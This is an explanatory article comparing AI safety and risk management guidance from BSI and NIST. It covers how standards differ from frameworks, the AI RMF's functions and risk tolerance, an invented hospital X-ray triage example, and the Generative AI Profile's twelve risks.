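# AI safety and risk management guidance from BSI and NIST

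## What are BSI and NIST, and what kinds of document do they publish?

The British Standards Institution (BSI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish much of the guidance that companies and public bodies use to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. NIST is a government agency that publishes frameworks and test methods for free. BSI is a non-profit company with a royal charter that sells British editions of international standards and standards that it develops itself. Neither body can fine a developer, order a model off the market or make anyone follow its guidance. Their documents matter because buyers write standards into contracts and legislatures refer to frameworks in statutes.

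BSI and NIST both date back to 1901. Congress created NIST as the National Bureau of Standards, to look after US weights and measures. In London, the Council of the Institution of Civil Engineers set up an Engineering Standards Committee that later became BSI, according to *British Standards Institution BSI*, an entry in the construction industry wiki Designing Buildings.

### What a standard is

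A standard is a document, agreed by consensus in a recognised body, that sets requirements or recommendations for repeated use. For example, an international standard sets A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimetres. No law requires stationers to use that size, but they do, so the paper fits the printer. A standard can also set requirements for a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to steer an activity and correct itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the central AI standard in BSI's catalogue, is one such standard.

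In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which an auditor can check, and "should" marks a recommendation, which the reader is free not to follow. An auditor therefore cannot certify an organization against a document that contains only recommendations.

A standard differs from a law, a regulator's rule or a company policy in who writes it and whether anyone has to follow it. If a hospital buys an AI tool for reading X-rays, the hospital must comply with data protection law, which courts enforce. The medicines regulator, under a separate statute, can keep the tool off the market if it breaks the rules for medical devices. The manufacturer sets its own policy on who signs off new versions and can change that policy at any time. People from many organisations agree the text of a standard, so the manufacturer cannot change it alone, but need not follow it unless the hospital's purchase contract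 requires it or a law gives the standard legal effect.

NIST mostly publishes what it calls frameworks, which are looser than standards. A framework is a voluntary set of outcomes that an organisation adapts to its own case, and it has no pass mark. The best known here is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. It is not strictly a standard, because NIST wrote it without needing the agreement of a consensus committee, though journalists and vendors often call it one.

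BSI promotes the voluntary nature of standards as an advantage. Its *Working with Governments to Inspire Trust Through Standards* offers governments a catalogue of over 60,000 British and international standards as a way to achieve policy results "without hard regulation". BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the UK government is more candid about the drawbacks. In it, the two parties agree that slow, rigid or out-of-date standards can hinder innovation, and that standards can create trade barriers as well as remove them. They also agree that standards are partly public goods, so the market alone will not supply enough of the right ones.

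### NIST: a measurement agency with two AI offices

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its main work is measurement, which includes calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials and keeping official time. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it has no AI inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Congress provides most of its funding year by year. When that funding lapsed, NIST posted a notice that most of its website would not be updated until it resumed. Public funding is also why NIST's publications are free. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a typical example, is available "free of charge" from a download address on its cover.

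Two parts of NIST work on AI. The Information Technology Laboratory, which has long produced NIST's computer security guidance, maintains the AI RMF. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced models. CAISSI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it but kept it within NIST (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Its name has included "Super Intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, which also led NASA to revise its explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). In NIST's documents, "super intelligence", or SI, is the new official name for AI and covers systems of any capability, including simple spam filters.

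NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and assesses the systems of US adversaries. Finally, it represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and works for US dominance of international AI standards. These last two tasks are trade policy, which doesn't make the centre's test methods wrong but does give readers in the UK and EU reason to keep them in mind.

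In practice, the two offices' work overlaps. Vassilev works in the laboratory's Computer Security Division, and Maia Hamin, one of his co-authors on the 2025 text, worked at the AI Safety Institute. Other co-authors came from outside the agency, including a professor at Northeastern University.

### BSI: a charter, an agreement and a shop

BSI operates under two documents. The older is its Royal Charter, which BSI says was first awarded in 1929 and which lists the company's purposes. One is to "set up, sell and distribute" standards, so selling them is part of BSI's founding purpose. Another is to sell assessment, testing, certification, training and consultancy, provided this does not harm the work on standards. The BSI group therefore includes a commercial arm that certifies companies, sometimes against standards that BSI itself publishes, and this double role creates problems.

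The other is the memorandum with the government, signed in September 2024. In it, the government recognises BSI as the UK's national standards body and the only producer of British Standards. The parties do not intend the memorandum to be legally binding, and either can end it on a year's notice after consultation. BSI (2024) acknowledges that its status has no statutory backing, and notes that the agreement has existed in various versions for more than 40 years and was last changed in 2002, before the 2024 version.

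BSI funds its standards work from sales of standards, an annual government grant and, when needed, the profits of its commercial businesses. The grant goes towards activities that the market might not support. Under the memorandum, if the standards side makes a loss, BSI will normally cover it with profits from certification and its other commercial businesses. The government accepts that these businesses could not cover large losses indefinitely if the market for standards shrank badly. Money may not move from the standards work to the commercial businesses, a rule that BSI and the government call the ring fence. BSI must spend the grant only on its work as national standards body, keep it entirely separate from the financing of its other activities, and account for it.

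Most readers have to pay for BSI's standards or find a library that subscribes, though BSI promises free copies to courts, coroners' inquests, police investigations and commissions of inquiry. The entry for BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026), for example, has a button to buy it. The price makes it harder for outsiders to question a developer's claims. Anyone can download the AI RMF and question a developer that says it follows the framework, but a journalist or customer has to buy ISO/IEC 42001 to find out what a developer has promised by saying it follows that standard.

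### How a text comes about

BSI's AI standards pass through a committee called ART/1. Its members come from companies, universities, government and consumer groups, and BSI's staff organise the work but do not decide the content. The committee seeks consensus, which in standards work means that no important interested party keeps opposing a point of substance after a real attempt to meet the objections. Unanimity is not required.

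Under BSI's rulebook, BS 0, someone proposes a standard, the committee drafts it, the public comments on the draft, and the committee works through the comments before it approves the text. Under the memorandum, the government's representatives on the committee also indicate whether the government is likely to accept a draft British Standard for regulation or purchasing. They do this before the draft goes to the public and again at final approval. They have no veto, but the committee has a strong reason to change the text if they say the government could not use it.

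Most AI standards with BSI's name on them, though, come from SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of two worldwide federations of standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ART/1 works out the British position and sends experts, and BSI casts Britain's one vote. At the main voting stage, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. BSI then chooses whether to publish the result as a British Standard. It has less choice over European standards, because the European bodies CEN and CENELEC generally require their members to adopt what they publish and withdraw conflicting national standards. Neither is an EU institution, and BSI has remained a member of both since Britain left the EU.

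The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States in ISO, and NIST staff take part as experts among others. This arrangement fits what NIST, in a report from its contractor series, calls the country's "private sector-led approach" to standards. BSI's counterpart in ISO is therefore ANSI, and comparing BSI directly with NIST means comparing a publisher of consensus documents with a government laboratory.

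NIST's procedure is simpler. Staff write a draft, often with outside co-authors and sometimes after a workshop, and publish it for comment. They read the comments, revise the draft, and issue a final version or another draft, without holding a vote. In early 2026 the agency invited comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about testing language models. It allowed 39 days for comments on the draft of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the new edition of the text by Vassilev and colleagues, and 90 days for its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it.

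An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is a very long time in AI, and a determined bloc of companies can weaken it along the way. But the consensus process builds support among the people who will have to use the standard, because they have already argued over it. NIST can publish within months, but commenters have no vote, and a change of administration can change what the agency wants to write about.

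### Reading the labels

British labels list the bodies that have adopted a text, with the latest on the left. For example, BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 is an ISO and IEC standard that the European bodies adopted and BSI then published in a 2026 edition. Several of the British examples in the table come from the AI Standards Hub, a UK website that lists standards relevant to AI. The meanings given for the NIST AI numbers come from NIST's own key to its series.

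| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BS | A British Standard of UK origin | BS 0, on how to write standards |
| BS ISO/IEC | The British edition of an international standard | BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, on the robustness of neural networks |
| BS EN | The British edition of a European standard | BS EN 18037:2025, on cybersecurity assessment by sector |
| PD | A "published document", with less standing than a full standard; often an ISO technical specification or report | PD ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness |
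| PAS | A "publicly available specification", quicker to produce, usually with a sponsor that pays for the work | |
| BSI Flex | A short document that BSI revises in successive versions while the subject is still moving | |
| NIST AI 100 | Reports | AI 100-1, the AI RMF |
| NIST AI 600 | Profiles, which fit the AI RMF to one technology, sector or use | AI 600-1, on generative AI |
| NIST AI 800 | Documents from the centre now called CAISSI | AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks |
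| SP | "Special publications", in numbered subseries by subject | SP 800, on computer security |
| IR | Interagency or internal reports, often on research or workshops | IR 8621, on AI incidents |
| SP 2400 | New in late 2026, for documents on SI | SP 2400-102, on attacks against machine learning |

BSI publishes PAS and Flex documents, but they are not British Standards. Under the memorandum, BSI must keep them from being confused with formal standards, and it aims to turn them into British Standards where the market will accept that. NIST has two series numbered 800. SP 800 covers computer security and dates from 1990, while NIST AI 800 is a recent series on advanced AI from a different part of the agency, so "NIST 800" could mean either.

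The SP 2400 series looks like the successor to the NIST AI series. NIST now calls the AI 100-2 reports "historical" and has numbered their new edition SP 2400-102, based on the old number. Similar numbers don't always mean the same subject, however. SP 2400-801 is the draft on uplift, whereas AI 800-1 dealt with the misuse of powerful models.

The label "initial public draft", or "ipd" at the end of a NIST reference, matters more than any of these numbers, because it means that NIST has published the text for comment and may still change it a good deal. In early December 2026 both SP 2400-102 and SP 2400-801 have this status. Comments are open until 18 December for the first and, according to NIST, until 22 February 2027 for the second. A company that claims to follow either one is relying on guidance that may change. NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which cover matters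 such as encryption, are compulsory, at least for US federal agencies, but none of the AI documents in the table is a FIPS.

### Risk, safety, security and trustworthiness

The word "risk" has two meanings in this literature, so people who write about AI risk often misunderstand each other. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and the effect may be good. In the product safety tradition, set down in ISO/IEC Guide 51, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment.

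Risk in the product safety sense can differ greatly from risk in the organisational sense. Suppose a company's health chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gives dangerously wrong advice in one of every 100,000. The product safety risk is the danger to about ten people a year, weighted by how badly each could be hurt. The organisational risk is the effect of those ten cases on the company's goals, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. If the company buys insurance and adds a disclaimer, its organisational risk falls, perhaps by a lot, but the danger to those ten people stays the same.

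The two senses overlap if a company counts its users' safety among its objectives, as a decent one does. But the organisational definition doesn't require this, and companies have an ingrained habit of measuring risk by its effect on themselves. The October 2026 draft of a NIST guide on technology risk, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), aims to help organisations state their risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can weigh them against other business risks. That is a sensible aim within a company, but those terms are a poor measure of what happens to people outside it.

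Safety is the narrower idea. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST took this wording for the AI RMF from ISO/IEC TS 5723, the vocabulary that BSI sells with a PD label, so the two bodies share the definition. Security means protecting a system against people who attack it, steal from it or tamper with it. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign in heavy rain has a safety problem. If someone puts stickers on the sign to fool the camera, the car has a security problem that causes a safety problem. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a security failure that may harm no one, at least at first.

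Trustworthiness is broader than safety or security. NIST uses the term to cover both, along with reliability, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. A lending model that rejects good applicants because of where they live is untrustworthy in this sense, though it puts no one's life or health at risk. Much of what BSI and NIST publish concerns trustworthiness in this broad sense, so a document with "trustworthy AI" in its title may contain little about preventing physical harm.

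Misuse is hard to classify under these terms. When a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, the system has done what its user asked, without a break-in or a malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, puts cyberattacks on AI systems in one group and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" in another, which places misuse under safety. But CAISSI treats chemical and biological weapons as matters of national security.

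## How does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework work?

The AI RMF is a 42-page document on how organisations should find, measure and deal with the risks of the AI systems they build or use. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's web overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST published the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. It mentions generative AI and large language models only in passing, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

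NIST already had frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, so it explained in an appendix why AI needed its own. Training data may not match the setting where the system is used, or may become outdated. Retraining can unintentionally change a system's behaviour. Developers find it hard to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and testers find it hard to decide what to test.

### Harm, tolerance and when to stop

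NIST groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. Harm to people includes injury to individuals or the loss of their rights or economic opportunities, discrimination against groups, and damage to a whole society, for instance to democratic participation. Harm to an organisation means disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money or a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the global financial system and supply chains as well as to the natural environment.

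The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST took part of this wording from ISO 31000, but it includes harm to individuals, communities and the planet, so a company can't use the definition to exclude harm outside the organisation.

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear a risk, including harm to outsiders, in order to achieve its objectives. Organisations should follow any limits that regulators or professional bodies have already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own where there are none. NIST also advises against trying to remove all risk, since some failures will happen anyway and trying to prevent every one leaves less time for the most serious ones.

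NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where nobody can yet work out what risk tolerance to set. This limitation is serious for the most advanced models, because there is no agreement on what chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable.

NIST sets a limit of sorts in one passage, which recommends that an organisation safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" until it has the risks under control. NIST's examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and the presence of catastrophic risks. Because the passage covers development, it could apply to a model still in training. But this is a recommendation in a voluntary document, NIST does not define "catastrophic", and developers judge their own models, so a developer that considers its model acceptable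 can follow the guidance without stopping.

### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's idea of trustworthiness, which covers far more than safety, breaks down into seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable:** the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger people, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
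- **Accountable and transparent:** people can find out what the system did and who answers for it.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means for them.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects people from intrusion and leaves them some control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** it does not discriminate. NIST adds that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be unfair, for instance if disabled people cannot use it.

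NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. This makes sense because a system that gives wrong answers is not much use, even if it is private and well explained.

The characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. Suppose a hospital adds random noise to its training data so that nobody can identify individual patients. If it has 50,000 records from one ethnic group, the noise averages out. If it has only 200 from another group, the noise may hide the pattern and make the model less accurate for those patients. The hospital has then gained privacy but lost accuracy and fairness. NIST describes this as a problem of data sparsity. It also describes a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. For example, a short scoring rule that a doctor can check by hand may miss cases that an opaque neural network would catch.

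Measurement can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not which side to favour. According to NIST, that choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST also warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which implies that a developer cannot make up for poor safety with excellent privacy.

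### Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

The second half of the document, which NIST calls the Core, sets out the work of managing AI risk. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, gives people responsibility, trains them | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it could help or hurt | 5 | 18 |
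| Measure | Tests the system and keeps watch on it in use | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, reduces the risks, responds to failures | 4 | 13 |

Each category is a broad outcome made up of more specific outcomes called subcategories. For example, the outcome for the category MEASURE 2 is that the organisation has evaluated its systems for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its 13 subcategories, the most in any category, include one each for safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST words the subcategories as descriptions of an organisation that has already done the work, not as commands with "shall".

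Govern applies to the whole organisation. It includes keeping a list of the AI systems in use, planning how to retire them, and checking suppliers. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The other functions apply to one system at a time. Under Map, a team writes down what the system is for, who will use it, what it cannot do and how people will oversee it, and then makes a first decision on whether to proceed. Under Measure, the organisation tests the system before release and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it makes the final decision on whether to deploy, deals with the largest risks first, and plans for incidents.

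NIST expects most users to begin with the Govern and Map functions, but they may take the functions in any order, repeat them, and apply only the subcategories that suit them. A company that applies only ten of the 72 subcategories can therefore accurately say that it uses the AI RMF.

Under MEASURE 2.6, one of the subcategories that matter most for safety, the organisation shows before deployment that the system is safe, that it can "fail safely", and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has done what it can to reduce it. The organisation also sets the tolerance, and a higher tolerance makes this outcome easier to achieve.

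MANAGE 2.4 covers switching a system off. The organisation needs working mechanisms, and people who know they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or results are "inconsistent with intended use". "Supersede" here means bypass. This wording fits malfunctions better than misuse, because a model that helps someone plan an attack may be performing exactly as its developer designed it. NIST also wrote MANAGE 2.4 without discussing systems that might resist a shutdown.

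Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations start with the most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure. That list should be short for a tool with one narrow task. For a powerful general-purpose model, it could include the risks that people worry about most, and documenting them would be enough to meet MEASURE 1.1. MEASURE 3.2 adds only that organisations consider ways to track risks that current techniques can't assess well.

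Organisations can also do most of the checking themselves. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors". This is better than having developers assess their own work, but the "and/or" makes outside assessment optional.

### The Playbook and profiles

The 72 outcomes are brief, and many give readers little idea of what to do. NIST therefore runs a companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, which has an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list for each outcome. On residual risk, for instance, the Playbook's *Manage* page suggests that organisations record which risks they have accepted or passed on to others, and set up a procedure for telling the system's buyers about them.

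The Playbook also gives more detail on when to deactivate a system. The reasons listed in NIST's text on MANAGE 2.4, as reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, include risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance and problems it lacks the capacity to fix, either of which may make deactivation necessary. This partly closes the gap on misuse, since a system can exceed a risk tolerance without malfunctioning.

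NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full, and users may adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, evidently thought readers needed something more direct, and in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* it set out to distil the recommendations into "more actionable instructions". The Playbook is also becoming dated, as the reading lists for the first category of Manage contain nothing later than 2022.

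A use-case profile fits the AI RMF to one setting, such as hiring. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many sectors share, such as the use of large language models. An organisation can also write two profiles of itself, one describing how it manages AI risk now and the other how it wants to, and use the differences as a to-do list. NIST provides no template for profiles. A profile mainly adds the judgement of someone who knows the field about which of the 72 subcategories matter most there and what they mean in practice.

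### An invented example: flagging urgent chest X-rays

Westmoor is an invented hospital, and the numbers in this example are also invented. It takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 800 show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung. The radiographers who take the images mark the ones that look urgent, but they miss 15% of the urgent cases, or 120 a year. Those images wait in the ordinary queue, and a radiologist reads them the next day instead of within the hour. Westmoor is considering a tool that scans each new image and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. Radiologists would still read every image.

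A fifth of the X-rays and a fifth of the urgent cases come from portable machines that staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to move. The rest come from fixed machines in the radiology department.

**Govern.** The hospital starts by recording that the medical director is responsible for the risk and the head of radiology runs the tool day to day. Staff add the tool to the hospital's list of AI systems. The contract requires the supplier to give notice before changing the software. If the supplier's servers fail, the radiographers will go back to marking images by hand.

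**Map.** Next, the project team records that the tool is for sorting the queue for adult patients, not for diagnosis, and that no one may use it as a reason to leave an image unread. The team notes that the tool could hurt patients whose urgent condition it misses, as well as patients pushed down the queue by false alarms. Westmoor's doctors estimate that one in ten patients with a missed urgent condition suffers serious harm from the delay, so the present system leads to about 12 such harms a year.

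The hospital can compare the tool with that figure. NIST lists the lack of such a human baseline as one of the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because people and AI systems do tasks differently. Westmoor can get one fairly easily, since radiologists eventually find every case the radiographers missed.

The board then sets the tolerance. The tool may miss no more than 10% of the urgent cases among the images it reads, and no more than 15% in any group of patients, so that no group is worse off than today.

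**Measure.** The supplier advertises a miss rate of 3%, based on images from other hospitals. Someone from outside the project team tests the tool on 500 urgent images from Westmoor's own archive. The tool misses 40 of them, or 8%, which is within the overall tolerance.

Westmoor then splits the results by machine. The tool misses 16 of 400 images from fixed machines, or 4%, and 24 of 100 bedside images, or 24%. These samples are small, and NIST wants test results to include a measure of uncertainty. The true miss rate could plausibly be between about 2.5% and 6.5% for fixed machines, and between about 17% and 33% for bedside ones. Even the low end of the bedside range is above the 15% limit. The hospital would not have learned this from the supplier's figure or its own average.

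The team also runs the tool on images with nothing urgent in them, and it wrongly flags one in ten. On the fixed machines alone, that would mean about 3,100 false alarms a year, roughly five for every correct flag. The radiologists accept this because a false alarm adds little work, since they would have had to read the image anyway.

**Manage.** The hospital can now compare its options by the number of urgent cases that each would miss in a year.

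| Option | Bedside (160 urgent cases) | Fixed machines (640 urgent cases) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers mark every image | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Tool reads every image | 38 | 26 | 64 |
| Tool reads fixed-machine images, radiographers mark the rest | 24 | 26 | 50 |

Westmoor chooses the last option. The residual risk is 50 missed cases and about five serious harms a year. The hospital records those numbers and tells the doctors who rely on the queue.

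It also sets a trigger for withdrawal. If the tool misses 16 urgent cases in any three months, the head of radiology switches it off without asking permission. That is 10% of the 160 urgent cases that the fixed machines normally produce in that time. At a miss rate of 4%, the hospital expects six or seven misses, so chance alone will hardly ever set off the trigger.

Ten months later, Westmoor replaces its fixed machines. The new images look slightly different from those the supplier used to train the tool, and over the next three months it misses 18 urgent cases. The Playbook calls this kind of decline "drift", and NIST suggests regular monitoring as the remedy. The head of radiology switches the tool off.

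But 18 misses out of 160 is about 11%, and the radiographers miss 15%, so switching the tool off makes things slightly worse for patients, at least at first. The best argument for switching it off anyway is that nobody yet knows why the miss rate rose or whether it will keep rising. Under MANAGE 2.1, organisations take account of alternatives that don't use AI, so Westmoor should have compared its trigger with the radiographers' miss rate when it set the trigger. It could then have planned for radiographers to mark the images alongside the tool during any investigation. Either that or switching the tool off would satisfy the AI RMF.

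### Two hospitals, opposite decisions

Eastmoor, another invented hospital, has the same patients and machines as Westmoor and gets the same test results. Its board sets the tolerance at 3%, the figure in the supplier's brochure. The tool misses 4% even on the fixed machines, so Eastmoor rejects it and continues to miss 120 urgent cases a year, while Westmoor misses 50. A third hospital could set its tolerance at 25% and also use the tool at the bedside. All three could work through every subcategory and truthfully say they had followed the AI RMF.

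NIST deliberately left the level of acceptable risk open because it is "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". The framework was meant to work for any AI technology, in any sector and under any country's laws, so NIST wrote a catalogue of outcomes and avoided "one-size-fits-all requirements". There is a good case for this, since no single threshold would suit every use. A miss rate of 4% may be fine for a tool that sorts a queue when a radiologist reads every image afterwards, but it would be alarming in a tool that sent patients home without anyone looking at their X-rays. NIST also has no authority to impose a threshold, and a medical regulator knows far more about chest X-rays.

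NIST defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, but Westmoor's patients, not its board, bear the risk of an untreated collapsed lung. NIST tries to include such people through feedback from outsiders and a way for users and affected communities to report problems. But under MEASURE 1.3, organisations consult affected communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The board that sets the tolerance therefore also decides how much the patients' views are needed.

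This objection is weaker where a regulator has already set limits, as medical regulators often do, than for general-purpose models, where the developer may be choosing a level of risk for people who have never heard of it. NIST could have partly answered the objection, without setting any numbers itself, by asking organisations to publish their risk tolerances. MAP 1.5 only asks them to determine and document those tolerances, so a customer who hears that a supplier follows the AI RMF should ask what tolerance it set and who chose it.

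### Version 1.0 is still the current text

NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to a notice on its main page for the document, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's *Executive Summary* mentions that the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove certain references. NIST says it will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework. None of these notices gives a date. Under the numbering system in the 2023 text, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST also expects to hold a formal review, with outside input, by 2028.

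Some websites refer to new versions of the framework that NIST has not announced. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, a vendor's blog post, reports that NIST published a draft of version 2.0 on 8 April 2026, with a profile for AI agents. NIST's main page for the framework lists no such draft, but it does list a concept note about critical infrastructure dated 7 April, which may be the source of the report. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an article on a site about risk templates, has a new version number in its title but advises readers not to wait for a final revision. The programme page of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, updated on 30 September 2026, announces no new version either, so a company that claims to comply with "AI RMF 2.0" is citing a version that NIST has not issued.

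### A profile for critical infrastructure

On 7 April 2026 NIST announced that it would write a profile for critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives energy, water and transport as examples of the sectors involved. So far NIST has published a two-page plan, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which describes what the profile should cover but contains no guidance for operators to follow.

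The profile is meant to point operators to particular risk management practices and help them explain what they need to the companies that supply their AI. The help with suppliers may be more useful. A water company that can state its needs precisely can write them into a contract, which makes them binding on the supplier even though the profile is voluntary.

Infrastructure operators need AI systems to have properties that an office chatbot can do without. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. One that degrades gracefully loses its functions gradually. A fail-safe system ends up in a harmless state when it breaks, like a railway signal that turns red when the power fails. Sheh and Stanley's examples include robots and vehicles with a deterministic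 fail-safe controller. In such a design, a neural network might steer while a much simpler device, which engineers can test thoroughly, stops the machine if it goes outside fixed limits.

Not all of this will be easy to combine with current AI. The note's first example is AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within tested guardrails. Such agents usually run on language models, which can give different answers to the same question. Developers can reduce that variation, but even a deterministic system can be wrong, and it will repeat the same error every time. Sheh and Stanley promise to cover the trade-offs between competing AI techniques, and this looks like one of the harder ones.

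They also promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", but do not commit NIST to setting thresholds. The profile may therefore leave operators in the same position as Westmoor and Eastmoor. The *Concept Note*, the web page that goes with the plan, says NIST has set up a "community of interest" to gather material, with a mailing list and plans for a Slack channel. At the end of September, the laboratory's programme page did not mention a draft of the profile.

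Operators are adopting AI without waiting for the profile. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is already becoming essential to running the US energy grid, transport and communications, and find that few guardrails have emerged. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They argue that safeguards are affordable now but will become very expensive once operators have built AI into their systems. If they are right, the profile will do the most good for the shrinking number of operators that have not yet signed their contracts.

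## What does NIST advise on generative models, misuse, agents and incidents?

The AI RMF applies to any AI system, from a spam filter to a chatbot, so it contains little about particular dangers. NIST began to add more specific guidance on 26 July 2024, when it announced five AI resources, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). They included the final version of a profile for generative AI and a draft on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful models. NIST has since turned mostly to security and to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Much of that later work is still in draft.

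### The Generative AI Profile (final, July 2024)

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the same main title as the AI RMF, so people usually call it the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
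| Confabulation | False statements that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucinations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats and incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or inferences about a person from scattered information |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
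| Human-AI configuration | People who rely on a system too much, avoid it needlessly or become emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale, whether deliberate or not |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets |
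| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody checked properly |

Weapons information and dangerous content are the two risks most directly related to physical safety. Confabulation can also threaten it when people act on false output. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. NIST also lists physical harm among the effects of abusive images. A cyberattack can injure people, for example by disrupting a hospital, but NIST describes that risk mainly as one to systems and data.

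NIST tags each risk with the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it affects. These tags are not much help in picking out the physical dangers, because NIST applies "Safe" to data privacy and environmental impacts as well as to weapons, though not to bias or intellectual property.

NIST reported in 2024 that language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. It also said that making a biological weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, and that specialised biological design tools might help more than chatbots do. NIST relied on studies from 2023 and early 2024, which provide little evidence about current models.

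The suggested actions fill about 35 pages. NIST counted just over 200 of them, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted over 400 in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), which may reflect an earlier draft. NIST lists each action under a subcategory of the AI RMF and names the risks it addresses, so a reader can find the ones that address weapons.

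Several of those come under the Govern function. Before developing a highly capable model, the organisation plans how it will periodically test the model for dangerous capabilities and how it will respond to the results. It sets minimum thresholds that a system must meet to be approved for release. It also plans how to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Under Measure, the organisation checks the training data for weapons information and verifies that the finished system properly handles requests for help in making weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions having protocols for deactivating a system when necessary.

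All of this is more concrete than the AI RMF, but NIST again leaves it to developers to choose the thresholds.

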